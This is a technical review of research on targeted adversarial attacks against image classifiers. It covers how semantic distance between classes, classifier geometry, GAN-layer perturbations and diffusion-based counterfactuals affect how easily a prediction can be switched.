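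The results are slightly biased towards close targets, probably because classifiers confuse similar classes and already predicted the target class for a few images before the attack. C&W's success rate for CLIP's closest targets on EfficientNetV2-B0 is one percentage point higher than its fooling rate, and an attack can succeed without changing the label only if the classifier already predicted the target. Such images are far too few to explain the gap between 28% and 1%.

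### How distant the distant targets were

For each source class, Filus and Cruz-Duarte also ranked the classes by how similar their weight vectors in the classifier were to that of the source class. They then recorded the final prediction's rank on a scale from 0 for the source class to 1 for the least similar class. A target picked at random would average about 0.5.

The highest average for any attack and classifier was 0.49 with WordNet's most distant targets and 0.57 with CLIP's. PGD reached almost every target, so its average is close to the average rank of the targets themselves, and it can't be higher than these maximums. The classes furthest in meaning from the source class were therefore about as far from it in the classifier's weights as a random class would be.

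This fits the geometry of the last layer, where a class has a few close relatives and many other classes lie at roughly equal distances from it. The experiment therefore in effect compared a close relative with an almost arbitrary class. It had no targets at intermediate distances, so it can't show whether the difficulty keeps rising from moderately distant to very distant classes or levels off once the target is no longer a relative.

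The ranking also helps explain why the four measures gave different results for close targets. These targets were easier to reach when they were also close according to the classifier's own weights. When the attacks aimed at the closest class, the highest average rank was 0.23 for both CLIP and WordNet, 0.27 for BERT and 0.34 for TinyLLAMA. The three weaker methods reached 26% of CLIP's targets and 27% of WordNet's, but only 14% of BERT's and 11% of TinyLLAMA's.

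The target classes closest to the original class in WordNet were as easy to reach as those closest in CLIP, even though WordNet, unlike CLIP, contains no information about appearance. This is fairly good evidence that a taxonomy can predict which targets are easy to reach. However, classes that are close in WordNet usually look alike too, and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of semantic closeness from that of visual similarity.

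*Similarity-driven adversarial testing of neural networks* (Filus and Domańska, 2024), an earlier study from the same group, used two methods to choose close and distant targets, one based on WordNet and the other on the weights of the classifier under attack. Filus and Cruz-Duarte dropped the weight-based method because classifiers differ in which classes they treat as similar, so a comparison of several classifiers would use different targets for each. Having both methods is still useful for studying semantic distance. If a class that is close to the original in WordNet but far from it in the classifier's weights is as hard to reach as an unrelated class, then meaning matters only through the classifier's own representation.

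### The size of the change for each pair of digits

Burkard and Lagesse measured the size of the perturbation for every pair of handwritten digits. They trained LeNet, a small image classifier, on MNIST and ran C&W with κ = 0 on 100 images of each digit, recording the Euclidean length of the perturbation needed to reach each of the nine other digits. Because these searches were slow, they used only ten images for the rest of their experiments, choosing for each digit the image whose lengths came closest to the average.

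The average perturbation length over all pairs was 2.28, with pixel values scaled to a range of 1. The easiest pair needed 1.21 and the hardest 3.84, which is 3.2 times as much. Burkard and Lagesse trained 100 copies of the network, and these figures varied little between copies. The standard deviation was 0.03 for the average, 0.10 for the easiest pair and 0.09 for the hardest, so the spread between pairs is not due to chance in a single training run.

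Changes to the network's design raised or lowered perturbation lengths overall. Hiding a random half of the input pixels during training raised the average length to 2.63, while making the network's filters skip every other position lowered it to 1.60. But in every variant with detailed figures, the hardest pair needed a perturbation at least 2.5 times as long as the easiest pair did.

The choice of target can therefore change the perturbation size severalfold, even with only ten classes. It is unclear whether this difference follows the classes' similarity in meaning. Burkard and Lagesse expected a 3 to be closer to an 8 than to a 4 because of its shape, although 3 is numerically closer to 4. They also expected a horse to need a smaller change to become a camel than to become a lizard, but they tested only digits and did not compare the perturbation lengths with a separate measure of similarity.

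#### Differences between images

The perturbation needed also depends on the source image. In *Selection of Source Images Heavily Influences the Effectiveness of Adversarial Attacks*, Ozbulak, Anzaku and colleagues (2021) took 19,025 ImageNet photographs that seven classifiers all labelled correctly. They perturbed each photograph to fool one classifier and recorded the smallest perturbation that also changed another classifier's prediction. For about half of the photographs, random noise or a change in contrast, within the same limit on pixel changes, was enough to change at least one classifier's prediction.

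The smallest perturbation tended to be shorter when the two most probable classes had closer probabilities. The correlation between the ratio of the two probabilities and the perturbation's Euclidean length was −0.64 for PGD and −0.59 for C&W. This confirms that an image near a competing class needs less change, but it is only indirect evidence about semantic distance, because the competitor can be any class and the perturbation didn't have to lead to that class.

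Average lengths differed by up to 1.01 between random samples of 1,000 photographs. If an experiment used different images for close and distant targets, a difference between the images could therefore look like an effect of semantic distance. Filus and Cruz-Duarte avoided this problem by perturbing the same images toward both targets.

In the same study, Ozbulak and colleagues chose a random target class for each photograph. If the attack failed within the allotted number of steps, they replaced the target with another random class, up to five times, to avoid difficult combinations of image and target. This was sensible for a study of images, but if distant targets are harder, it discards the cases that would show the difference and can remove the effect from the results altogether.

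Some methods for measuring minimum perturbations have a similar limitation. Scionis and colleagues let a chosen class guide the search but accept any wrong label as a valid result. The perturbation length they obtain therefore estimates the distance to the nearest wrong class, even when a different class guided the search. To compare close and distant targets, an experimenter would have to keep searching until the classifier predicted the chosen class.

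*The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) defines the risk for a pair of classes as the probability that an imperceptible perturbation can make a classifier assign an image of the source class to the target class. Keeping the target fixed and averaging over all source classes gives the target's risk, which measures how easily the classifier can be pushed towards that class overall. Each source class counts equally in the average, so common classes don't dominate. Comparing a pair's risk with the target's average would show whether that source class is unusually close to the target.

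### Classes that are easy to leave or easy to reach

Jere, Rossi and colleagues (2019), in *Scratch that! An Evolution-based Adversarial Attack against Neural Networks*, show that it matters in practice whether classes are considered in pairs or separately. They fooled classifiers with visible scratches, made by recolouring the pixels along a few lines or curves. Their algorithm used no gradients. It tried many sets of colours, kept those that raised the target class's probability and lowered the source class's, and varied them to produce the next set. For a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10, they reported the average number of queries a successful attack needed for every ordered pair of the ten classes.

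Sorting their counts into animals and vehicles shows that both kinds of image needed fewer queries, on average, to reach a class in their own group. An animal image needed an average of 1,767 queries to reach another animal class and 2,953 to reach a vehicle class. A vehicle image needed 2,442 to reach another vehicle class and 3,970 to reach an animal class.

The direction of the switch also mattered. Turning "ship" into "plane" took 704 queries, while turning "plane" into "ship" took 3,157. WordNet similarity and the similarity of two weight vectors are the same in both directions, so they can't explain this difference. The boundary formula can explain it because it also depends on the image. Photographs of ships may lie closer to the boundary than photographs of planes do.

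Much of the asymmetry comes from the individual classes. "Ship" was the hardest target and took an average of 4,222 queries, while "plane" was one of the easiest, at 2,004. Images of cars and trucks were the hardest to move to any other class, at about 4,350 queries each, and images of deer were the easiest, at 1,607.

To remove these general differences, we can calculate the number of queries expected if a pair of classes had no special relation. This is the average for the source class plus the average for the target class, minus the overall average of 2,761. The table compares the expected and observed numbers for four pairs in both directions. The WordNet similarity is based on the shortest path between the two classes in the hierarchy.

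| Source and target | Queries observed | Queries expected | WordNet similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| truck to car | 1,400 | 3,550 | 0.333 |
| car to truck | 2,462 | 4,540 | 0.333 |
| dog to cat | 677 | 1,990 | 0.200 |
| cat to dog | 1,169 | 1,900 | 0.200 |
| ship to plane | 704 | 1,480 | 0.167 |
| plane to ship | 3,157 | 4,350 | 0.167 |
| bird to plane | 889 | 1,470 | 0.067 |
| plane to bird | 1,456 | 2,280 | 0.067 |

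All eight switches took fewer queries than expected. Even the switch from "plane" to "ship", which took many queries, took few for a target as difficult as "ship". Once the general difficulty of each class is removed, the two classes are fairly close in both directions, whereas the raw counts alone would suggest that planes are far from ships and ships are close to planes.

Birds and planes are the exception to the pattern the taxonomy predicts. WordNet places them far apart, but both appear in photographs as winged shapes, often against the sky, and switching between them took few queries. WordNet also barely distinguishes one animal and vehicle pair from another. The similarities of these pairs all lie between 0.050 and 0.077, while the number of queries ranges from 889 for bird to plane to 6,393 for car to deer. Jere and colleagues concluded that semantic similarity probably makes an attack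 easier but that a simple tree such as WordNet doesn't capture it well enough.

Their counts measure search effort, not perturbation magnitude. The averages cover only successful attacks, so they may understate the difficulty of pairs on which the search often failed. They attacked 500 images, only five or six for each ordered pair, so individual entries are noisy and the averages for animals and vehicles are more reliable. The algorithm could also use colour values outside the range of a real image, which makes the changes hard to compare with ordinary pixel perturbations.

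### Where predictions land when no one chooses the target

When an attack accepts any wrong label, the resulting class shows which boundary the image crossed. In *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet*, Ozbulak, Van Messem and colleagues (2021) examined 289,244 perturbed images that fooled a second classifier besides the one attacked. The perturbations came from PGD and C&W attacks that targeted random classes on the first classifier. A chosen target rarely carries over to a second classifier, so the label there depended largely on the second classifier's own geometry.

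In 71% of cases, the new label was among the second classifier's five most probable classes for the unperturbed photograph. The new label also tended to be close to the original label in the ImageNet hierarchy. More errors fall within larger groups by chance, so the table also shows the share that would stay within the group if each new label were chosen at random from the other 999 classes.

| Group | Classes in the group | Errors that stayed in the group | Share expected at random |
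|---|---|---|---|
| Canines | 130 | 84.6% | 12.9% |
| Birds | 59 | 71.4% | 5.8% |
| Felines | 13 | 51.3% | 1.2% |
| Crustaceans | 9 | 46.9% | 0.8% |

The percentage is highest for canines, but the small groups exceed chance by a much larger factor. Nearly half of the perturbed crustaceans became another crustacean, almost 60 times the share expected by chance. A perturbation designed to move one classifier's prediction to an unrelated class could therefore make another classifier mistake a lobster for a crab. The tendency was weaker for man-made objects than for living things.

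These results support the idea that related classes have nearby boundaries, but they don't measure how much nearer those boundaries are. Suppose a dog image needs a change of length 0.50 to become "wolf". An attack that always finds the nearest boundary will produce "wolf" whether "lobster" needs a change of 0.51 or 5.0. The landing class shows which boundary came first along one route, but not how far away the next one was. Ozbulak and colleagues also allowed PGD to change each pixel by up to 38/255 of the brightness range, which is enough to carry many images well past the first boundary.

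#### Predicting the landing class from distance

Pan and colleagues compared four measures of distance between classes to see which best predicts the wrong class assigned to an image after an FGSM attack. The measures, none of which uses the meaning of the class names, were the straight-line distance between the centres of two classes, a version of it adjusted for the angle between the centres, the distance between the centres after compressing the data to two dimensions, and a "hopping" distance. For the hopping distance, they linked every image to its nearest neighbours and counted the links on the shortest route from an image to the other class.

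Hopping distance left the least uncertainty about which class an error would land in. Its hops follow the images, so it can find a place where two classes touch, while a straight line between the class centres ignores how each class is spread out. Pan and colleagues used hopping distance to list the four classes where errors would most likely land for each of four networks. The lists were 99.9% and 94.4% accurate for two networks trained on CIFAR-10, but only 64.8% accurate for one trained on clothing images and 55.3% for one trained on MNIST digits.

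The result for digits is only slightly better than chance, because any four of the ten classes would account for about 40% of errors if the errors were evenly spread. The high accuracy on CIFAR-10 is also ambiguous, because Pan and colleagues obtained each list by summing each landing class's likelihood over all source classes. If a few classes tended to receive images from all source classes, accuracy would be high even if the distance between particular pairs hardly mattered. Targets differed greatly in this way in the scratch experiment.

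#### The effect of adversarial training

Adversarial training changes which wrong classes a model predicts. Abreu, Vaska and Helus (2022), in *Addressing Mistake Severity in Neural Networks with Semantic Knowledge*, trained several versions of ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 and applied untargeted perturbations of increasing length. They measured how close the wrong predictions were to the true class in WordNet, and how many were in the same superclass as the true class, using CIFAR-100's 20 superclasses. The two measures showed almost identical trends.

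The adversarially trained classifier's mistakes were considerably further in meaning from the correct class than the ordinary classifier's, on both clean and strongly perturbed images. Adversarial training discourages a classifier from relying on patterns that people can't see, and Abreu and colleagues suggest that these patterns also carry information about which classes are related. Another possible reason is that the two classifiers fail on different images, so the comparison covers different sets of mistakes. But under the most severe versions of 19 everyday corruptions, such as blur or changes in contrast, the adversarially trained classifier's mistakes were the closest in meaning for six types and the ordinary classifier's for four. A third classifier, trained first on images perturbed towards related classes and then on ordinary images, did best on the other nine.

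While training that third classifier, the researchers also tried to perturb each training image towards one of the five classes closest to its own in WordNet. Early in training, perturbations of length 1 reached these targets much less often than perturbations of the same length produced some wrong label, so the researchers raised the limit to 2.5. Even a class that is close in WordNet can thus be considerably harder to reach than the class that needs the smallest perturbation, at least early in training.

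#### Errors on unaltered images

Classifiers also make mistakes on unperturbed images, and these mistakes follow a similar pattern. Filus and colleagues trained eight networks on 100 ImageNet classes and drew two maps for each network. One linked the classes with the most similar weight vectors, and the other linked the classes the network most often confused. The two maps overlapped more for networks whose weight-based links joined classes with a more specific common ancestor in WordNet.

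The links were less specific than those in WordNet. When Filus and colleagues built a single map for each network, the common ancestor of two linked classes had an average depth of 7.1 to 7.6, compared with about 8.5 for maps built from WordNet similarity. On the path to "golden retriever", depth 7 is "animal" and depth 14 is "dog". The linked pairs ranged from very close relatives to classes that share only a very broad category. One network linked the robin to the stage, perhaps because both appear against similar backgrounds and some instruments resemble branches. It also linked the toucan to the green mamba, a snake with similar green markings. If such links reflect nearby boundaries, these pairs would be easy to switch between even though their meanings are far apart.

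An ordinary error can be treated as a class change that requires zero perturbation, because the image already lies on the wrong side of a boundary. Frequent confusion between two classes therefore shows that some images of one class lie in the other's region, but it doesn't show how far correctly classified images are from that region.

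## Changing activations inside a GAN

Perturbing a GAN's activations changes the content of the picture it generates, such as the shape of a mountain or the colour of a dog's fur, and the experimenter can choose which layers to perturb. Dunn, Hanu and colleagues (2020) report the most detailed measurements in *Investigating Distributional Robustness* and a later version of the same paper. They used BigGAN, which can generate pictures of any of the thousand ImageNet classes, and measured how the size of the perturbation needed to change a prediction varies with the layer and the classifier. They chose the target classes at random, so whether it also varies with semantic distance remains open.

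### What the layers of a generator control

The layers of a generator control different aspects of the picture. Yang, Shen and Zhou (2019) measured this in *Semantic Hierarchy Emerges in Deep Generative Representations for Scene Synthesis*. They trained StyleGAN, a generator that receives a version of its random input at every layer, on photographs of bedrooms, living rooms and dining rooms. They generated 500,000 images and used existing classifiers to score them for properties such as the type of room or the lighting. For each property, they took the 2,000 highest-scoring and 2,000 lowest-scoring images and found the flat boundary that best separated the inputs that produced the two groups. They then moved the inputs of 1,000 new images a fixed distance in the direction of higher scores, one group of layers at a time, and measured how much the score rose.

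In this 14-layer generator, the first two layers mainly set the layout of the room and the next four set the objects in it. The six after that control attributes such as lighting and materials, and the last two control the colours. Twenty people who compared the altered images mostly agreed with this division. For objects, they picked layers three to six in 90% of their answers.

Turning a living room into a bedroom also worked best in layers three to six. The sofa became a bed and pillows, while a lamp stayed in place. The same push in the first two layers only shifted the viewpoint. So in this generator, layers three to six are the most effective place to change the type of scene. The evidence is indirect, because Yang and colleagues measured the effect of a fixed push and did not look for the smallest push that switches a prediction. All three kinds of room are also close in meaning.

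BigGAN's layers receive the label of the class to draw along with the random input. Dunn and colleagues keep that label fixed during their search, so later layers still draw a volcano after an earlier layer's activations change. This probably helps keep the source class visible in the picture.

### How the search works

Dunn and colleagues choose a source class and draw a random input, and BigGAN generates an image from the two. They discard the image if the classifier doesn't assign it to the source class. They then pick a random target class and add a perturbation to the generator's input and to the output of each of its 18 layers:

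new output of layer *i* = *g*<sub>i</sub>(new output of layer *i* − 1) + *p*<sub>i</sub> × *σ*<sub>i</sub>

Here *g*<sub>i</sub> is the computation that layer *i* performs, *p*<sub>i</sub> contains one number for each neuron, and *σ*<sub>i</sub> contains the standard deviations of those neurons' activations. If a neuron's standard deviation is 0.05, a value of 2 in *p*<sub>i</sub> changes its activation by 0.1.

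The search uses gradients to reduce a loss borrowed from the C&W attack:

loss = highest class score − target's score

The loss reaches zero when no class scores higher than the target. The perturbation magnitude is the length of all the *p*<sub>i</sub> joined into one list:

magnitude = √(‖*p*<sub>0</sub>‖² + ‖*p*<sub>1</sub>‖² + … + ‖*p*<sub>18</sub>‖²)

The search starts with a low cap on this magnitude and raises the cap after every step until the classifier predicts the target class. In a smaller experiment on MNIST digits, the cap started at 0.1 and grew by 0.001 per step. Raising the cap faster changes the prediction sooner but tends to produce a larger perturbation.

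This design makes the reported magnitude depend on how long the search takes. On the digits, the cap is 1.1 after 1,000 steps and 2.1 after 2,000. If a distant target takes more steps to find, the reported perturbation can be larger even when a smaller one would have worked. An experiment comparing close and distant targets this way would need to check how much its results change when the cap rises more slowly.

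People then judged whether each image showed the source class, showed something else, was unclear, or showed nothing meaningful. One version of the paper used a single judge who didn't know the study's purpose, while the final version used a majority vote. The voters rejected 24% to 42% of BigGAN's original images, depending on the classifier and the layers tested, which left 95 to 161 images for each combination.

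### Switches to unrelated classes

Many of the published examples change the prediction to a semantically distant class. The classifier labels a Pomeranian "American lobster" after the search changes the colour of the dog's fur and dulls the glints in its eyes and nose. A sea snake is labelled "crossword" after the snake moves and the sea floor becomes rougher. A bookcase is labelled "consommé", a clear soup, after the contents of some shelves change and the wooden frame becomes thicker. The examples for the adversarially trained classifiers include a palace that is labelled "throne".

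Sometimes the change includes something that resembles the target class. To change the prediction for a mountain tent to "Norwich terrier", the search flattened the mountains and added what Dunn and colleagues call a "suspiciously dog-shaped rock formation". But nothing in the described change to the Pomeranian resembles a lobster, except perhaps the new colour.

Dunn and colleagues selected these images to illustrate the range of possible changes, so they aren't a fair sample. But they show that a classifier's prediction can change from a dog to a lobster while people still see the dog. With perturbations allowed at all layers, the search produced such changes for more than 80% of the images on each of the four classifiers.

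### The size of the change at different depths

The four classifiers were a standard ResNet50, a stronger EfficientNet-B4 and two adversarially trained versions of ResNet50. The "Engstrom" version was trained on perturbations of limited Euclidean length, and the "Fast" version was trained on single-step perturbations that changed each pixel by at most 4/255. Dunn and colleagues ran the search on all 18 layers of BigGAN, then on the first, middle and last six separately. The table gives the mean magnitude of the perturbations that produced the target class.

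| Classifier | All layers | First six | Middle six | Last six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 4.2 | 89 | 4.2 | 7.4 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 36 | 97 | 22 | 24 |
| Engstrom (adversarially trained) | 36 | 33 | 21 | 141 |
| Fast (adversarially trained) | 35 | 29 | 22 | 102 |

Changes in the first six layers mainly affect shapes and settings, and those in the last six affect textures and small details.

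The adversarially trained classifiers need a larger change than ResNet50 in the GAN's last six layers, 14 times as large for Fast and 19 times for Engstrom. The paper's text calls these magnitudes "lower", but this must be a mistake, since the table shows the opposite and the paper treats the result as evidence of greater robustness. Fine changes in texture resemble the small pixel changes used in adversarial training, so the training also gives some protection against them.

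In the first six layers the order reverses, and the adversarially trained classifiers switch predictions after a change about a third as large as the ordinary classifiers need. Dunn and colleagues suggest that ordinary classifiers rely mainly on texture, which early-layer changes leave largely intact. Adversarial training makes a classifier rely less on texture and more on larger features, such as shape and setting. Early-layer changes can easily alter these features, which can also be unreliable, for example when a classifier treats a background as evidence for the object in front of it.

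Adversarial training also tends to lower accuracy on ordinary images, which could leave the source class with a smaller lead for the perturbation to overcome. This can't be the whole explanation, because a smaller lead should make switching easier at every depth, but these classifiers are harder to switch than ResNet50 in the middle and last layers.

A follow-up study supports the result for early layers. In *Exposing Previously Undetectable Faults in Deep Neural Networks*, Dunn, Pouget and colleagues (2021) perturbed only BigGAN's first six layers to fool EfficientNet-B4, then showed the images to two adversarially trained classifiers. These classified 27% and 24% of the images correctly, compared with 56% and 53% of images whose pixels had been perturbed to fool EfficientNet-B4. Adversarial training therefore helped much less against early changes in the generator than against pixel changes.

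In the middle six layers, changing EfficientNet-B4's prediction takes an activation change of 22, about as large as for the adversarially trained classifiers and five times as large as for ResNet50. A stronger classifier can therefore require as large a change at this depth without adversarial training, which complicates the comparison between the two kinds of training.

### Are the middle layers the easiest?

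For every classifier in the table, the smallest magnitude is in the column for the middle six layers. Dunn and colleagues advise against comparing columns, so this may not mean that predictions are easiest to switch there.

One reason is the number of activations, which usually grows as the generator builds the full-size image. In a second generator, used for faces, the first layer has 8,192 activations and the last group has about 8.4 million, so the same average change per activation gives a perturbation 32 times as long in the last group. Measuring the average change per activation would therefore make late layers look easier to use than they do in the table, and early layers harder. For EfficientNet-B4, the order of the middle layers (22) and last layers (24) could easily reverse.

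The search is another source of error, because it evidently did not find the minimum perturbations when it could change all 18 layers. An all-layer perturbation can leave the first six and last six layers unchanged, so the smallest one can't be larger than the smallest perturbation in the middle six. Yet for three of the classifiers, the average all-layer perturbation is 1.6 to 1.7 times as large as the average middle-layer one. The averages cover slightly different sets of images because the judges excluded some, but this is unlikely to explain such a large and consistent gap.

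The search may have spread the change over layers where it had little effect. Suppose a change of length 22 in the middle layers is enough to produce the target class, but the search also makes a change of length 22 in the early layers and another in the late layers, neither of which contributes anything. The total length is then √(3 × 22²), or about 38, which is close to the 36 and 35 in the table.

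The searches on six layers may also overshoot, by an unknown amount. If their errors are as large as that of the all-layer search, several differences between columns could be due to search error. For example, the Fast classifier needed a magnitude of 29 in the first six layers and 22 in the middle six, a ratio of 1.3, and the Engstrom classifier needed 33 and 21, a ratio of 1.6. The only differences that clearly exceed this error are the large magnitudes for ordinary classifiers in the early layers, the large magnitudes for adversarially trained classifiers in the late layers, and ResNet50's low magnitudes in the middle and late layers.

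For ResNet50, the perturbation magnitude in the generator's last six layers is 0.08 times that in the first six. For the Engstrom classifier, which has the same architecture but was adversarially trained, it is 4.3 times as large. Adversarial training thus raised the magnitude needed in late layers, relative to early ones, about fiftyfold. This comparison holds even if early and late layers have different units, because any fixed conversion between them would change both ratios by the same factor. Whatever measure an experimenter uses, the best generator depth for switching a prediction depends heavily on the classifier.

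Measuring the pixel distance between the original and changed images would allow a more direct answer. The 2021 study measured this distance for 1,000 images, though only for the first six layers, and all of them had moved further than 3, the usual limit for pixel attacks. Pixel distance also has a weakness as a common measure. If a dog moves a short way across a lawn, many pixels change but the content stays nearly the same.

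### What random targets leave open

Because the targets were random, the table mostly covers switches between unrelated classes. Only about 5% of ImageNet class pairs have a weight similarity above 0.1 in GoogLeNet, so a set of 148 random targets should contain about seven that are this similar to the original class. That is too few for a reliable comparison, even if the existing perturbations were sorted by semantic distance. The table therefore can't show whether changing the prediction from Pomeranian to "American lobster" took a larger perturbation than changing it to another breed of dog.

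A new experiment would need to address the effect of the judging, because the averages leave out images in which the source class had disappeared. Large perturbations are more likely to destroy the source class, so if distant targets need larger perturbations, the hardest cases will drop out most often and the difference between close and distant targets will look smaller than it is. With close targets, a small change might turn a wolf into a real husky, and the judges would then exclude an easy switch because the new label was correct.

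The 2021 study used eight pairs of closely related classes, including wolf and husky, palace and castle, and orange and lemon. Dunn and colleagues generated at least 200 switches for each pair on EfficientNet-B4, but they didn't publish the perturbation magnitudes, so readers can't compare them with the average of 97 for random targets in the same layers. The comparison would have been imperfect anyway, because the later search required the target to lead every other class by a set margin.

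The same study shows that the generator can limit how the search changes a prediction. The researchers trained a classifier to rely on a false clue, labelling citrus fruit "orange" if leaves were present and "lemon" if not. When the search turned oranges into "lemons", it visibly removed leaves in 69% of cases. When it turned lemons into "oranges", it added leaves in only 11%, probably because BigGAN rarely generates lemons among leaves. A large perturbation in a GAN can therefore mean that the generator has difficulty producing an effective change, even if the two classes are close for the classifier.

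Dunn and colleagues' experiment on faces comes closer to varying the distance of the target. The classifier predicted whether each face had each of 40 attributes, such as "eyeglasses" or "wearing hat". Changing one prediction was very easy, but changing all 40 at once was difficult. They settled on a fixed set of ten attributes and required the classifier to predict that all ten were present. The set included both "goatee" and "no beard", and both "bald" and "blond hair", so no real face could fit the target well.

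Difficulty rose with the number of changed attributes, which could be counted as a distance. But Dunn and colleagues attribute this at least partly to pursuing many goals at once, and they give no magnitudes for different numbers of attributes, so the result concerns search effort more than perturbation size.

### Measuring the change in the image

Čermák and Adam (2022), in *Adversarial Examples by Perturbing High-level Features in Intermediate Decoder Layers*, also perturb activations inside a generator, but they minimise the distance between the original and final images instead of the length of the perturbation. An encoder turns a photograph into a latent code, and the generator, which they call a decoder, reconstructs the image from it. They search for a perturbation to add at one of the decoder's layers.

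The search also runs in the opposite direction from Dunn and colleagues' method. It starts with a perturbation that already makes the decoder produce an image of the target class, such as broccoli, and each step brings the image closer to the original, such as a dog. If a step would make the classifier stop predicting "broccoli", the search looks for a shorter step that keeps the prediction. The classifier therefore predicts "broccoli" for every image along the way, and the last image's distance from the original is an upper bound on the image distance needed to switch the prediction.

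For ImageNet, Čermák and Adam perturbed three layers of the generator BigBiGAN and compared the results by eye. Perturbing the first layer turned a bird entirely black against a uniform background. Perturbing the second changed features such as the length of the beak, and the changes at the third were almost like ordinary pixel perturbations. Dunn and colleagues found the same order in BigGAN. Čermák and Adam give no distances for the three layers, so their comparison can't show at which layer the prediction is easiest to change.

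The effect of the starting image is another reason to distrust small differences between depths. Starting from a different picture of broccoli hardly changed the final image for the third layer but changed it greatly for the earlier layers. One whitish starting image made the final bird whiter. A search that reached the true minimum would give the same distance from every starting point, so this strong dependence suggests that the early-layer searches often stopped elsewhere.

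All the ImageNet switches went from an animal to broccoli, which Čermák and Adam chose for its distinctive features. They fixed the target class because a search that accepted any wrong class might make a trivial switch, such as from one dog breed to another. This assumes that related classes are easier to reach, which the experiment could not test because it had no closely related target class.

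Their MNIST results allow a rough comparison between a chosen target and an easily reached one. They ran both their search and the C&W attack on pixels with a chosen target digit, and again with any wrong digit allowed. The table gives the Euclidean distance between the original and final images, averaged over 90 images.

| Classifier | Pixels: chosen digit | Pixels: any wrong digit | Decoder: chosen digit | Decoder: any wrong digit |
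|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10.07 | 7.85 | 16.78 | 15.28 |
| Adversarially trained, limited Euclidean length | 28.33 | 22.50 | 33.56 | 29.06 |
| Adversarially trained, limited change per pixel | 23.51 | 19.26 | 29.56 | 25.44 |

An attack that changes pixels has to move 22% to 28% farther to reach a chosen digit than to reach any wrong digit, but an attack through the decoder has to move only 10% to 16% farther. If the easiest wrong digit is usually a similar one, the choice of target seems to matter less inside the generator.

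The decoder can produce only certain images, which may add a large fixed amount to the perturbation needed for every switch and make the proportional difference smaller. The search for any wrong digit starts from an image of another class and may settle on a digit that isn't the nearest, which would overstate the distance to the nearest one. The comparison measures how much harder it is to reach a chosen class than an easy one, and doesn't rank the digits by meaning or appearance.

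### Similar digits in latent space

A handwritten 4 can look much like a 9 but not much like a 0, so digits provide pairs of classes that clearly differ in similarity. They also make it harder to tell whether a perturbation fooled the classifier or changed what the image shows. Čermák and Adam warn that even small perturbations near the generator's input can completely change an image's meaning, so they recommend perturbing intermediate layers.

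If an experiment kept cases in which a 4 had really become a 9, similar digits would look easy to switch even if the classifier never made a mistake. Removing those cases would discard many of the smallest changes between similar digits.

In the final version of their study, Dunn and colleagues compared an ordinary MNIST classifier with an adversarially trained one, using a small generator whose layers they split into an early and a late half. When they perturbed the late layers, changing the adversarially trained classifier's prediction took larger perturbations. When they perturbed the early layers, the success rate at each perturbation size was almost identical for the two classifiers. Adversarial training therefore didn't help against early-layer changes to digits, but it also didn't do the harm it did on ImageNet. They suggest that coarse and fine features differ less in small images.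 The ImageNet images in their experiments have about a thousand times as many pixel values as an MNIST digit.

They also tried to keep the activations realistic. Some layers of this generator end with a function that replaces negative values with zero, so they added the perturbation before this function. A perturbation added afterwards could make the values negative again and give the next layer an input that it never received in training. A large magnitude might then partly reflect a generator that no longer works properly.

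In *Generating Adversarial Attacks in the Latent Space*, Shukla and Banerjee (2023) trained a GAN to alter images of digits so that a classifier would assign them to a target class. They chose the pair 4 and 9 because the two digits are hard to tell apart. They altered nine images of 4s to produce the prediction "9" and plotted the classifier's penultimate-layer activations. The original and altered images formed two separate clusters, and the change mostly pointed from the source cluster towards the target cluster. They did not plot a dissimilar pair in the same way, so the result doesn't show that 4 is closer to 9 than to other digits.

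Their success rates are also weak evidence about how easy a class is to reach, because the classifier was trained together with the generator to assign the altered images to the target. On MNIST, the rate ranged from 78% for the target "5" to 98% for "6". With "6" as the target, the classifier's accuracy on unaltered images was only 54%.

For comparison, Shukla and Banerjee tested a simpler method that trains the classifier without altered images. It encodes a digit as a short list of numbers, moves this code towards the centre of the target class and turns the result back into an image. This resembles steering towards a class mean. The method reached the target "7" for 72.5% of images but the target "1" for only 0.07%, so some digits were far easier to reach than others. Shukla and Banerjee report these rates for all source digits combined and perturbation lengths only as overall averages,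 so neither can be used to compare changing a 4 to a 9 with changing a 0 to a 9.

Some digits are also easier to move out of their class than others. Le Coz, Herbin and Adjed (2022), in *Leveraging generative models to characterize the failure conditions of image classifiers*, trained StyleGAN2 on MNIST digits, half of which they had blurred and made noisy. They looked for the latent dimensions that most lowered the classifier's score for the correct digit. Some of these dimensions added noise to the image, while others bent the strokes or hid part of the digit.

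Le Coz and colleagues then measured accuracy at increasing distances from the centre of the correctly classified images. The classifier had more trouble with 3s and 9s than with 0s and 7s. One reason may be that 3s and 9s resemble more of the other digits, and the researchers mention that noise can make a 3 pass for an 8. But their search only lowered the score of the correct digit, without targeting a particular wrong one. An experiment on semantic distance would need to account for this difference between source digits, for example by comparing several targets for the same image.

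## Edits made with diffusion models and other counterfactual generators

To explain a classifier's predictions, researchers make counterfactual images, which are plausible versions of a photograph changed just enough for the classifier to predict another class. If a classifier labels a brown horse "zebra" once it has stripes, it evidently relies on stripes. Dunn and colleagues, who used a GAN to change predictions, counted a change only if people still saw the source class, but a counterfactual should visibly show the target class. The size of the edit therefore depends less on how easy the classifier is to fool and more on how much the original differs from a plausible image of the target class.

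That makes counterfactuals a natural place to look for an effect of semantic distance, but the two most detailed ImageNet studies used target classes chosen to be close to the source class.

### What the search minimises

Farid, Schrodi and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations*, write the goal as finding the image *x*′ with the lowest total of two terms:

total = λ<sub>c</sub> × loss for the target class + λ<sub>d</sub> × distance from the original

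The first term falls as the classifier becomes more confident in the target class. The second keeps *x*′ close to the original photograph. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026) calls these aims validity and proximity.

A search that can change pixels freely usually finds an adversarial perturbation that adds no visible features of the target class. A generator prevents this by limiting the search to images that look real.

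The weights λ<sub>c</sub> and λ<sub>d</sub> balance the two terms, so the final image's distance from the original is a compromise between them, not the minimum perturbation. The edit can also continue well past the decision boundary. For example, with the method described next, the classifier's average confidence in the target class was 0.93.

### One edit, step by step

Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, use a diffusion model that knows nothing about classes, so all information about the target comes from classifiers. Their process has 200 noise levels. They start at level 100 by mixing the photograph with random noise:

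noisy image = √*a* × original + √(1 − *a*) × noise

The number *a* shrinks as the noise level rises. Starting halfway preserves more of the original than starting from pure noise would.

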